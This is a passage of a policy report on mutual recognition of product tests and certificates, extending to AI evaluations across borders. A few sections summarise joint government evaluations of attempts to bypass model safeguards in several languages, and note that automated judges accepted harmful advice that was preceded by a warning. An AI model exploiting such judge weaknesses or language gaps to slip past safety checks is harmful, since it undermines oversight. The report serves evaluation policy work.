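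| Shared audit | One audit that several regulators designed together | Repeated visits | Sending its own inspectors on routine visits |
| Equivalence | Another country's rules as equally protective | All repeated checks, and the cost of adapting the product | Applying its own technical rules to imports |

For the hypothetical German X-ray tool, the American FDA could accept a German laboratory's count of the collapsed lungs the tool missed and still decide for itself whether to allow it. If the FDA accepted certificates, a German assessor would apply the American rules and the FDA would rely on the assessor's decision. Under equivalence, any tool that Germany allows could be sold in the United States.

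A shared audit is hard to rank because regulators need a lot of trust to agree on a common procedure and supervise the auditors together, but each still makes its own final decision about the product.

Under most mutual recognition agreements, the importing country keeps its own safety goals, rules and procedures, but accepts certificates from foreign assessors who apply them. Exporters therefore still have to build products that satisfy both countries' rules.

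Equivalence is rare because the importing country has to trust another country's legislators as well as its assessors. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples for goods. One is the EU's internal market, where a common court and the European Commission enforce the principle. The other is an arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, under which a product that is legal in one country can generally be sold in the other. The two countries have similar incomes, similar legal systems and a trade agreement dating back to 1922. Even so, their arrangement excludes road vehicles, gas appliances and therapeutic goods, a category that includes medical devices, so it would not help the maker of the X-ray tool.

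### What an exporter can save

Suppose an assessment costs $100,000 and a company wants to sell in five countries. Without recognition it pays $500,000. Suppose that with recognition, 30% of each further assessment stays national, for example because a country has its own rules on labelling. The company then pays

$100,000 + 4 × $30,000 = $220,000,

which is 56% less. For n markets, an assessment cost C and a national share s, the total is C × (1 + s × (n − 1)). If the national share is 80%, the company still pays $420,000. Recognition therefore saves little where the rules differ widely.

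Mutual recognition can also change which countries a company sells in. If the company expects to earn $50,000 from the fifth country before assessment costs, it will enter that market if the assessment costs $30,000 but not if it costs $100,000.

Cernat's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* describes a 2016 survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, who reported over 2,300 problems with conformity assessment. In more than 90% of these cases, procedures caused at least part of the difficulty, as opposed to the technical requirements themselves. A Greek maker of frozen yoghurt, for example, paid an extra €60,000 a year because no Greek body was accredited to issue the halal certificate it needed.

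A fixed cost like this falls hardest on small firms. The average small or medium-sized exporter in the EU sold less than €1 million abroad in 2020, so €60,000 would take more than 6% of its export revenue. For the average large exporter, with over €25 million in export sales, the share would be less than 0.25%.

### The EU and the United States, sector by sector

The EU and the United States concluded the first major agreement covering several sectors in 1998, after four years of negotiation. It has a common framework and six annexes, and other countries soon copied its design. The annexes have fared very differently:

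| Sector | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | In operation since December 2000 | Makers already used international standards |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb each other) | In operation since December 2000 | The same |
| Recreational boats | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 | The EU added requirements that the annex did not cover |
| Electrical safety | Never in operation | The American regulator insisted on reviewing European laboratories itself |
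| Medical devices | Never in operation, defunct since 2003 | The regulators did not finish building confidence in each other |
| Medicines (factory inspections) | Stalled until 2017, now in operation | The regulators assessed each other country by country |

When Correia de Brito and colleagues wrote, the medicines annex had not yet been revived, and the two working annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had hoped to include.

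Telecoms equipment was the easiest sector, and its annex has kept up with new rules. NIST still nominates American assessors to become EU notified bodies. It now also has a checklist for those that want to assess radio equipment against the EU's cybersecurity requirements, according to its *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements*. The annex on boats, by contrast, covered only safety, and it stopped working when the EU added limits on noise and emissions.

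But the telecoms annex also became less necessary after 1998, when the EU began to let manufacturers declare themselves that their telecoms equipment complied, so American exporters often no longer needed an assessor. Correia de Brito and colleagues see it as ironic that countries generally agree on recognition most easily in lightly regulated markets, where exporters need it least.

The annex on electrical safety failed because of a dispute over who could approve laboratories. Under its terms, OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, would rely on European authorities for on-site reviews of European laboratories. But OSHA insisted on its own visits and began charging for them in October 2000. It also rejected applications that were incomplete or not in English. American exporters had less at stake, because EU law already let them declare the safety of many electrical goods themselves.

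For **medical devices**, the EU and the US disagreed about risk. The EU let makers of low-risk devices certify their own products, while the FDA kept control of all devices. A three-year trial period, later extended by two years, ended without the joint work meant to build trust. The annex would have covered inspection reports on quality systems and some product evaluations, according to the Federal Register (1998), the US government's official journal. If it had worked, the X-ray company might have avoided the repeat check of its quality system.

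The FDA had similar doubts about **medicines**. It thought it had to examine each member state's laws and inspectors, while the European side expected it to trust them from the start. In 2017 the two sides revised the annex and carried out the assessments country by country. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) records that the FDA had confirmed seven member states by 1 November 2017 and all 27 current members by July 2019. Veterinary medicines were not fully covered until 29 May 2026, about 28 years after the original agreement.

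European importers no longer have to retest each batch of an American medicine if the manufacturer has already tested it in the United States. Since October 2025, EU authorities may also rely on FDA inspections of factories in other countries, for example in Asia. Both sides may still inspect any factory themselves, and the agreement does not yet cover human vaccines.

Trade negotiators wrote the 1998 text, but its success depended on independent American agencies that did not want to give up control and, by the FDA's account, had too little money for the extra work. In 2004 the European Commission concluded that it should sign no more such agreements with the United States and concentrate on sectors where both sides had first aligned their rules. The two sides had just reached an agreement of that kind covering 49 types of marine equipment, where both follow International Maritime Organization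 rules. The revival of the medicines annex suggests that the Commission was slightly too pessimistic. Regulators can learn to trust each other without identical rules, but they have to do the checking themselves, and the process can take decades.

### Common Criteria and the cap on recognition

Agreements between pairs of countries multiply quickly. If each of ten countries wants recognition from every other, they need

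10 × 9 / 2 = 45

bilateral agreements, or one joint arrangement. With 30 countries, the number of bilateral agreements rises to 435. A joint arrangement is much easier to run, but every member has to trust every other member's assessors, including the weakest.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards, come with a joint arrangement of this kind. Laboratories evaluate a product, and a national authority issues the certificate. The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs):

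| Level | What the evaluator examines, roughly |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Whether the security functions work as described |
| EAL2 | Also the basic design, the maker's own tests and obvious weaknesses |
| EAL3 | Also how the maker controls development, with more thorough testing |
| EAL4 | Also the detailed design and source code |
| EAL5 to EAL7 | Also increasingly mathematical descriptions of the design, up to formal proof |

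A higher level means a deeper examination, but not always a safer product. An EAL4 firewall with few functions may protect a network less well than a better firewall at EAL2.

Under the original arrangement of 2000, members accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4. Since September 2014, the general limit has been EAL2 plus the maker's procedures for correcting flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI (Germany's federal cybersecurity office, not the British standards body). If a German laboratory evaluates a firewall at EAL4, the other members normally have to accept only the EAL2 part of the work.

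The cap exists mainly because results become harder to compare as evaluations go deeper. Two laboratories can both confirm that a firewall blocks forbidden traffic, but when they search its source code for weaknesses, the result depends on the evaluators' skill, how long they look and how their national authority interprets the standard. Suppose laboratories in one country find 90% of serious flaws and those in another find 60%. Under mutual recognition, a maker that suspects a flaw in its product could choose the second country, and every importer would then have to accept the weaker check. Deep evaluations also took so long that some products were out of date before they were certified. National security is another reason for the cap, because a government that protects secrets with a product will want its own experts to examine it.

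Members can also recognize certificates at higher levels, up to EAL4, if they agree on a "collaborative protection profile", which sets out common requirements and tests for one type of product, such as disk encryption. Such a profile leaves laboratories much less room to interpret the standard. A smaller group of European countries also accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4, and at higher levels for smart cards and similar devices. Those countries worked together closely enough to check each other's laboratories in detail.

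The arrangement also lets countries join without their own laboratories. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Cyprus became a "certificate consuming" participant in August 2025. It accepts the other members' certificates but issues none that they must accept.

### Matching Singapore's labels with other countries' labels

Singapore has four levels of security label for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and door locks. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency describes the checks in *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* and lists the matching foreign schemes in *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*.

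| Level | What it adds | Matching foreign scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as security updates and no common default passwords | Japan's STAR-1 label and Britain's product security law |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of a European standard, EN 303 645 | Germany's IT Security Label |
| 3 | Security throughout development, and a laboratory's automated scan of the software | South Korea's "Basic" certificate |
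| 4 | A laboratory's attempts to break into the device | None |

The matches reflect both what each country requires of a device and how strictly it checks the device. South Korea always requires a test by an outside laboratory, while Singapore brings in a laboratory only at level 3, so matching the Korean certificate to a lower level would have undervalued it.

Two schemes rarely match exactly. Under Singapore's arrangement with Japan, which started on 1 June 2026, a maker with a Singaporean label must supply extra evidence on nine Japanese requirements, whereas most makers with a Japanese label need extra evidence on only one Singaporean provision. Both then go through a simplified application instead of a full assessment. This saves less work than automatic acceptance, but it allows the two countries to recognise each other's labels even though their requirements differ.

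Singapore's arrangement with Britain is also uneven. Britain treats any device with a Singaporean label as complying with its product security law, but a device that complies with British law can get Singapore's level 1 label through a simplified application.

Makers of the most secure devices gain the least from mutual recognition. Germany accepts level 2 and above, so a device that withstood a laboratory's attacks at level 4 gets the same recognition there as one at level 2. A maker that wants German customers to know its device passed the harder test has to tell them itself.

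CSA also forbids makers to use one partner's recognition to gain another's. For example, a maker that obtained its Singaporean label through a Korean certificate cannot use that label to get the German one. Without this ban, nine agreements would be enough to link Singapore and nine partners with one another. But a device that only complied with British law could then obtain a Japanese label through Singapore, even though Japan had never compared its requirements with Britain's. The ban protects partners from this, but it requires more agreements or assessments.

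Recognition also depends on the partner keeping its scheme running. Finland and Singapore agreed in 2021 to accept each other's labels at level 3 and above. Finland later closed its scheme, and the arrangement ended on 1 August 2025.

### One audit for five medical device regulators

The X-ray company needed to go through the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) for Canada. The program's five regulators designed one audit together, which avoided having to match different certificates. An auditor works through a common list of tasks based on ISO 13485 and, at each task, also checks the special requirements of the countries where the maker sells, which may include a different deadline for reporting injuries.

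The auditor grades each fault on a common scale from 1 to 5, with higher grades for faults that affect device safety more directly or keep recurring. The auditor must alert the regulators within days of a very serious finding. Because one audit replaces five, a bad result can cause trouble for the maker in five countries at once.

The regulators jointly assess the private organisations that carry out the audits, and each regulator decides how to use the reports. The FDA, for example, can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem.

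This joint control is probably why the programme succeeded where the 1998 annex on medical devices failed. The FDA helped to write the procedure and can watch the auditors, so it did not have to trust a foreign system it had no part in designing. The trade-off is that the programme covers only the maker's quality system, so each regulator must still judge the X-ray tool separately.

### The network of accreditation bodies

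Someone also has to vouch for the laboratories and certifiers in other countries. Accreditation bodies do this through Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). It succeeded ILAC, which dealt mainly with laboratories, and IAF, which dealt mainly with certifiers.

Experienced assessors from other countries examine an accreditation body's procedures and watch it at work. A body that passes joins the arrangement, and the other members treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own and re-evaluate it at intervals. ILAC had 90 full members when Correia de Brito and colleagues wrote. A separate agreement between each pair of members would have meant 4,005 agreements.

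The network also covers some private certification schemes. In April 2026 it signed agreements with the owners of several food safety schemes, including BRCGS and IFS, according to Global ACI's *Documents*.

Some governments voluntarily rely on this arrangement. Correia de Brito and colleagues call the trade agreement between the EU and Canada the most prominent case. Using the network takes fewer resources than negotiating a separate agreement about assessors, but a peer evaluation establishes only that an accreditation body works competently, not that a laboratory in one country knows another country's rules.

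### Effects on trade, including for countries left out

The most detailed estimates come from *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004), which covers trade in manufactured goods among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. For each industry, Chen and Mattoo recorded when two countries adopted a common standard or signed a mutual recognition agreement, then measured how imports changed. They controlled for anything that affected all of an exporter's or importer's trade in an industry in a given year, and for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance.

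In the model, each type of agreement has a coefficient β, which corresponds to a proportional change in imports of e^β − 1. Some agreements have "rules of origin", which reserve their benefits for products made in the member countries. For agreements without these rules, β was 0.636, so members' imports from each other rose by about 89%.

| Measure | Imports from other members | Imports from countries left out |
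|---|---|---|
| Common standard (effect of each EU directive) | +32% | +10% |
| Recognition without rules of origin | +89% | +118% |
| Recognition with rules of origin | More than tenfold | −38% |

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Chen and Mattoo attribute the tenfold increase to how little trade there was in the affected industries beforehand. The European Commission later judged that the EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand, which had rules of origin, had only a small effect on trade. The study also records whether an agreement existed, not whether it worked, and the first annexes of the EU-US agreement came into operation only in 2000, a year before the data end. Chen and Mattoo also acknowledge that governments may have signed agreements in industries where trade was already growing.

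Cernat, a trade official at the European Commission, puts the increase in exports at 15–40%, based on three studies, including a later version of Chen and Mattoo's. Those figures are more plausible, though Cernat argues for extending the EU's agreements, which the Commission negotiates. In a 2022 survey of some 200 respondents, mostly exporting companies, about a third used at least one of these agreements. Of those users, 80% gave lower costs as a reason for using them.

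Evidence on accreditation networks is thinner. Blind's *Mutual Recognition of Accreditation* examines trade in food, drink and tobacco from 2000 to 2008 with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Countries in the recognition arrangement for quality management certificates traded more with each other than other countries did, and the benefit was greatest for exports to rich countries. Membership may not be the only cause, since countries with good accreditation bodies often have good factories and ports too.

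Poorer countries outside an agreement can lose the most trade. In Chen and Mattoo's estimates, agreements with rules of origin reduced imports from excluded developing countries by about 40% and from excluded rich countries by 28%. Common standards raised imports from excluded rich countries by 34% but reduced those from developing countries by about 15%. A likely reason is that common standards were often stricter than the national ones they replaced, and firms in poorer countries found them more expensive to meet.

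Governments can avoid much of this harm by leaving rules of origin out of mutual recognition agreements. A European laboratory that is competent to test a German radio against Australian rules is just as competent to test a Vietnamese one, so Australia would lose no protection by accepting both certificates.

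## Recognising AI tests and certificates across borders

A European laboratory can test a radio against Australian rules because engineers in both places agree on what to measure and how. AI assessors rarely have such agreement to rely on. Governments have so far agreed mainly to compare their frameworks, exchange information and run tests together.

The need for recognition grows with the number of rules. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's charitable arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite databases listing more than 1,400 AI-related standards and over 200 American federal and state laws and regulations. They find that companies do not know which rules to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Their plan for standards bodies would make certification the "unifying layer", but a certificate can only serve that purpose if authorities in other countries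 accept it.

### What exists in late 2026

A **crosswalk** is a table that matches items in one framework with items in another. Singapore has mapped its AI Verify testing framework to NIST's risk management framework and to ISO/IEC 42001. Its assurance sandbox builds on this work. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*, the sandbox's 11 principles correspond to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process.

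A crosswalk matches the items in one framework to those in another, so a company can avoid writing the same document twice. Suppose 60 items in one framework have counterparts in a second framework of 120 items. A company that meets the first has covered half of the second. But matching items can differ in strictness. Both frameworks might require a robustness test, for example, but only one might require an outside laboratory to run it. A crosswalk also does not oblige anyone to accept the test result.

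Singapore has also signed **memoranda of understanding**. EnterpriseSG (2026), the country's enterprise and standards agency, presented five in June, three of them on AI:

- With the American National Standards Institute, it will exchange views and publications and look for common positions in international standards bodies.
- With the national standards bodies of Britain, South Korea, Australia and Canada, it will write toolkits, run cross-border pilots in sectors such as healthcare, and make joint proposals to SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI.
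- With Vietnam and Indonesia, it will hold workshops and share information.

None of the three AI memoranda commits a country to accept another's tests or certificates. Under the other two memoranda, on carbon credits, Gold Standard and Verra, which certify carbon projects, will recognise Singapore's accreditation body as a partner, and assessors will need accreditation before they can work in the programmes. The AI memoranda probably lack a similar clause because there is no established certification programme for it to cover.

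Customers can accept a foreign certificate without a mutual recognition agreement. WPH Digital, a Singaporean company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2026, told EnterpriseSG that its AI enquiries had since grown by about 30%, with notable interest from Thailand and the Philippines. The figure comes from promotional material, and demand for AI was growing anyway, so the certificate may explain only part of the increase.

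In Britain, UKAS worked with the City of London and the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification companies, to set up the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium. Its members include accreditation bodies, certifiers, standards organisations and research institutes. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs it, writes that it promotes ISO/IEC 42001, is working on a skills framework for AI assessors and wants to support mutual recognition of AI certificates. The skills framework could make assessors' work more comparable. But the consortium cannot commit regulators to recognising certificates, and its certifier members would profit from wider use of them.

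Article 39 of the EU's AI Act offers the clearest legal route. It allows an assessor outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. The assessor must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to pursue such agreements. Under one, a Japanese assessor could certify a face recognition system for sale in Europe, but it would have to apply the EU's rules rather than Japan's.

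| Arrangement | Form of recognition it reaches |
|---|---|
| Crosswalks | None, but they reduce paperwork |
| Singapore's AI memoranda | None, but the pilots could prepare for it |
| AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium | None yet; recognition is an aim |
| Global accreditation network | Acceptance of certificates by customers, and by regulators that choose to rely on them |
| Article 39 | Acceptance of certificates, once the EU has a suitable agreement |

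None of these arrangements by itself obliges a regulator to accept a foreign AI certificate, and no other agreement seems to. Few countries require such certificates, and the EU has hardly any notified bodies for AI. Some older schemes, such as the single audit for medical device makers, do apply to companies whose products contain AI, but that audit covers only the maker's quality system.

The EU could probably move fastest by extending its existing mutual recognition agreements, which list the product laws they cover. It would have to add the AI Act explicitly, because an old annex does not apply to new requirements, as was the case with the annex on boats.

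### How far three teams' results differed

The best evidence on whether countries could rely on each other's AI tests comes from a network of government institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It took that name around December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, as Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports. Its members have published three joint exercises:

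| | Pilot, 2024 | Languages, 2025 | Agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore and Britain |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Several unnamed models |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Handling harmful requests and attempts to bypass safeguards | Fraud, data leaks and hacking |
| Languages | 14 in the knowledge test | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |

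The models are now old, but the differences between the teams are still instructive. The pilot gives the clearest comparison, because three institutes ran the same model on the same public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* lists these scores:

| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, before correction | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
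| School maths, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The three teams' scores on the GSM8K maths test (the percentage of correct answers) first differed by 6.5 points, although all the teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found that their software extracted the final answers differently and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After Singapore's correction, the gap shrank to 1.6 points.

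The reading test (SQuAD 2.0) includes questions that the text does not answer. Its score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The 9.4-point gap here had a different cause. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams used basic ones. None of the teams had made a mistake, but if this had been a test of a dangerous capability with a limit of 80 points, only the American result would have triggered stronger safeguards.

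Laboratories in other fields check whether two results agree with a simple ratio:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the results and U₁ and U₂ their uncertainties, usually about two standard errors. A ratio of up to 1 counts as agreement. The published margins are 0.6 points for the British maths score and 0.5 for the American one, and 0.4 and 0.3 for reading. If these are single standard errors, the ratio is about 1.0 for maths and 9.4 for reading. The margins cover chance variation but not the choice of instructions, which mattered far more for the reading score. An authority that received only one of these reports would therefore have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

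### What languages and agents add

For the second exercise, members of the network translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged on average 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and were weakest against attempts to bypass the model's rules.

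The participants also compared human judgements with those of a language model, and the two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Often the tested model had opened with a warning but then given harmful advice, and the automated judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. A judge that works well in English may therefore be unreliable in other languages, so an importing country should check it on a sample of answers in its own language.

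Local law can also change what a test measures. Canada's team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but assessed the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test for misuse no longer did so under Canadian law, a problem that even a perfect translation would not have solved.

The third exercise tested agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. According to the report by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, the two models tested on fraud and data leaks behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of cases on average. Human judges disagreed with one automated judge on 15–36% of cases and with the other on 23–41%, more often than in the language exercise.

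The human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some marked unclear cases as impossible to assess, while others scored them as a pass or a fail. With 156 tasks per language, such differences can easily change a result by several points.

The part on hacking suggests which settings an agreement has to fix. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on two sets of security puzzles. The choice of puzzles had by far the largest effect on the results. Extra instructions to reason step by step made no significant difference, unlike in the pilot's reading test, and a larger budget for the agent's work hardly helped. On 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so two laboratories that each tried every task once could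 get quite different results. Five attempts gave almost as much certainty as ten.

### When to accept another country's test

These exercises support accepting test evidence from abroad, but not a score on its own. An authority should ask for the scoring code and the complete records that the network advises evaluators to keep. It can then rescore a sample to check whether the foreign team made an error like the one in the pilot.

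Partners can use different prompts in some tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to score answers by the same criteria, but to allow different prompts when measuring the most a model can do. If three competent teams measure a dangerous capability at 73, 78 and 83 points, an importing authority should use 83, because the lower scores may only be due to worse prompts.

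Laboratories should also have to pass a blind comparison before authorities rely on their results. Each would test the same reference model without knowing the others' scores, and would repeat the test whenever the methods changed. The pilot does not meet this condition, because the maths scores agreed only after the teams had compared their work. The scores differed at first even though the three teams' governments were close partners, so political trust is no substitute for checking the measurements.

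### Coalitions of countries

Most proposals nevertheless start from groups of countries. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three coalitions as candidates for writing safety standards. It covers standards, not certificates, but countries that cannot agree on a standard are unlikely to accept each other's findings on whether a system meets it.

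| Coalition | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

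The paper recommends using the three coalitions side by side. Like-minded countries could move quickly and later submit their standards to SC 42. Talks between the United States and China would focus on procedures that build trust, and the global committee would work on shared terms and system compatibility.

The ratings are the paper's own judgements, and its hopes for the Seoul group now look optimistic. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the next two exercises. In February 2026, NIST wrote that its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Even these partners share no safety threshold, because the EU's code lets developers set their own limits and the American government has not published its release framework. Shared interpretability methods are a strange choice for the slowest coalition, because interpretability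 research is changing so fast.

Countries should decide whose results to accept separately for each kind of check, based on how well each partner performs it. A country could accept laboratory reports from every partner that passes blind comparisons, but security findings from only two or three close allies. The agreement should let a country suspend recognition of one foreign laboratory without ending cooperation with that laboratory's country.

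### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a much stricter system. A new International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other areas with their own laws, and not individual companies. It would work like this:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
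3. The organisation checks whether the law is adequate and whether the regulator can enforce it.
4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified ones.
5. They also stop exporting important inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries.

In one version, countries would have to license companies, large data centres and models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Certification could also require countries to impose the trade restrictions. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each government hopes others will make. Here the restrictions would apply by default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them.

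The idea of having an international body assess countries comes from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering work. One advantage for AI is that national regulators would deal with the companies, so an international inspector would see fewer trade secrets. Examining the regulator also makes sense because its competence affects every certificate issued in its country.

The incentive to join depends on the size of the group. Suppose a country exports AI products worth $10 billion a year, and compliance would cost it $4 billion. It gains from joining if

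share of exports going to members × $10 billion > $4 billion,

so members must buy more than 40% of its exports. A small group would therefore have little power over outsiders unless it included the largest markets. The group could also fall apart if one of those markets left, a danger that Trager and colleagues acknowledge.

Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban. The X-ray tool might contain code written with the help of a model from an uncertified country, and nothing in the finished product would show it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than goods and that export controls would have to develop further. The larger obstacle is that countries have not agreed on minimum standards. Until they do, a ban would mostly punish countries for having different rules or the wrong allies. Governments could adopt the assessment of regulators much sooner,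 without the ban.

### Poorer countries and China

Both approaches could exclude countries that use AI but have few assessors. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared what each of the network's ten members did in the joint exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from judging answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform. Kiswahili was then among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable, and Kenya's staff were best placed to notice mistakes in it.

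National income is not the whole explanation, because Canada has no documented model runs either. Adan and colleagues also point out that public records cannot show whether a country chose its role. Their main argument still holds for recognition, because a country that contributes test questions but cannot repeat a test has to accept other countries' results without checking them. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of an exercise.

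That would be a good condition for any recognition agreement, though some countries will also need money for computing and permanent staff. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, the new organisation could monitor companies on behalf of countries that lack the capacity. This would lower the cost of joining but could leave those countries dependent on foreign assessors.

China is active in the main international standards bodies but does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes. A system without China would omit a major developer of AI, but including it would require overcoming deep suspicion. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* calls American distrust of China's influence on standards the main barrier to cooperation between the two countries. China might also refuse to join a group made up mostly of partners of the United States.

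There is some common ground on methods. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led mainly by Chinese researchers, calls for model evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence" and for countries to coordinate how they verify safety commitments. One of its three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also worked on the proposal to certify jurisdictions. The report does not represent any government's position, so it is not evidence that China would let foreigners inspect its companies.

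Chinese institutes and members of the network could begin by running the same public tests on a model that anyone can download, as in the pilot. Both sides would learn whether their measurements agree, without having to reveal secrets or accept each other's certificates.

### Weak assessors and secret tests

As with IT security certificates, developers could take flawed models to the least thorough laboratory. How much this matters depends on how countries combine the results. Suppose three laboratories test models for a dangerous flaw. Two detect it 90% of the time and the third only 60%, and their mistakes are independent:

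| Rule | Chance that a flawed model gets through |
|---|---|
| The developer picks the weakest laboratory | 40% |
| The developer tries all three and needs one pass | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 51% |
| All three test the model and one failure stops it | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.4% |

The last rule is expensive and also causes more safe models to fail. If each laboratory wrongly fails 5% of safe models, about 14% would fail at least once. A failure should therefore lead to a review rather than an automatic ban.

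Countries should recognise each other's failed test results before they recognise passes. A laboratory can prove a failure by showing the harmful answer, which others can try to reproduce, but it cannot prove a pass this way because a better tester might have found a failure. Developers should also have to report every attempt at certification in any country, so that they cannot disclose only the passes.

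Security tests are harder to share. Leaked questions about making a biological weapon could help a criminal and would also spoil the test. But an authority that sees neither the questions nor the answers cannot check a foreign test result and has to trust it.

The joint exercises relied mainly on public tests and simulated tools, so they have not settled whether the institutes can overcome this problem. Close allies could let each other's security-cleared staff watch a secret test without taking the questions home. In wider groups, a laboratory could show its skill on harmless tasks that require similar methods, although this would be weaker evidence.

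### Which checks countries could recognise first

| Check | What another country could accept | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Management audit | The certificate | It reveals little about the product |
| Laboratory competence | The accreditation, after a blind comparison | Few laboratories have experience with AI |
| Test report | The measurements and the full record | Prompts, scoring and language affect the result |
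| Risk threshold | The evidence, but not the verdict | Countries accept different levels of risk |
| Fundamental rights | Data on how a system treats different groups | Laws and values differ |
| National security | Warnings from close allies | Tests are secret and governments are rivals |

Management audits are the easiest to recognise because they have an international standard (ISO/IEC 42001), rules for auditors and a network of accreditation bodies. However, the EU does not accept that standard as proof of compliance with the AI Act, because the two define risk differently.

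Recognising **laboratories and their test reports** would be more valuable, because the reports concern the product itself. A Singaporean laboratory could count how many collapsed lungs the X-ray tool misses, and a German notified body could use the count. The notified body would still have to check whether the test images were representative of German patients and scanners, but this is much less work than repeating the test, and Germany would keep control of the decision.

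Setting a risk threshold involves a political choice. A country with few radiologists may accept a tool that misses 5% of collapsed lungs, while a country where the tool would replace experienced doctors may allow at most 2%. Both can rely on the same measurement of the tool's miss rate. But if one also had to accept the other's decision on whether the tool is safe enough, it would give up its right to decide how much risk its patients should bear.

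The same problem is worse for fundamental rights. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of male applicants and 21% of female ones. Laboratories everywhere can agree on those figures, but one country may presume discrimination because the women's rate is only 70% of the men's, while another may first ask whether the employer had a good reason for its criteria. A foreign assessor could apply the importing country's law, as under Article 39, but would need to know that law and how courts interpret it.

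**National security** will probably remain outside mutual recognition, because governments will want their own experts to test the most dangerous models, as they do with IT products that protect secrets. A government can still warn an ally that a safeguard has failed without revealing its test questions, and the ally can then run its own test.
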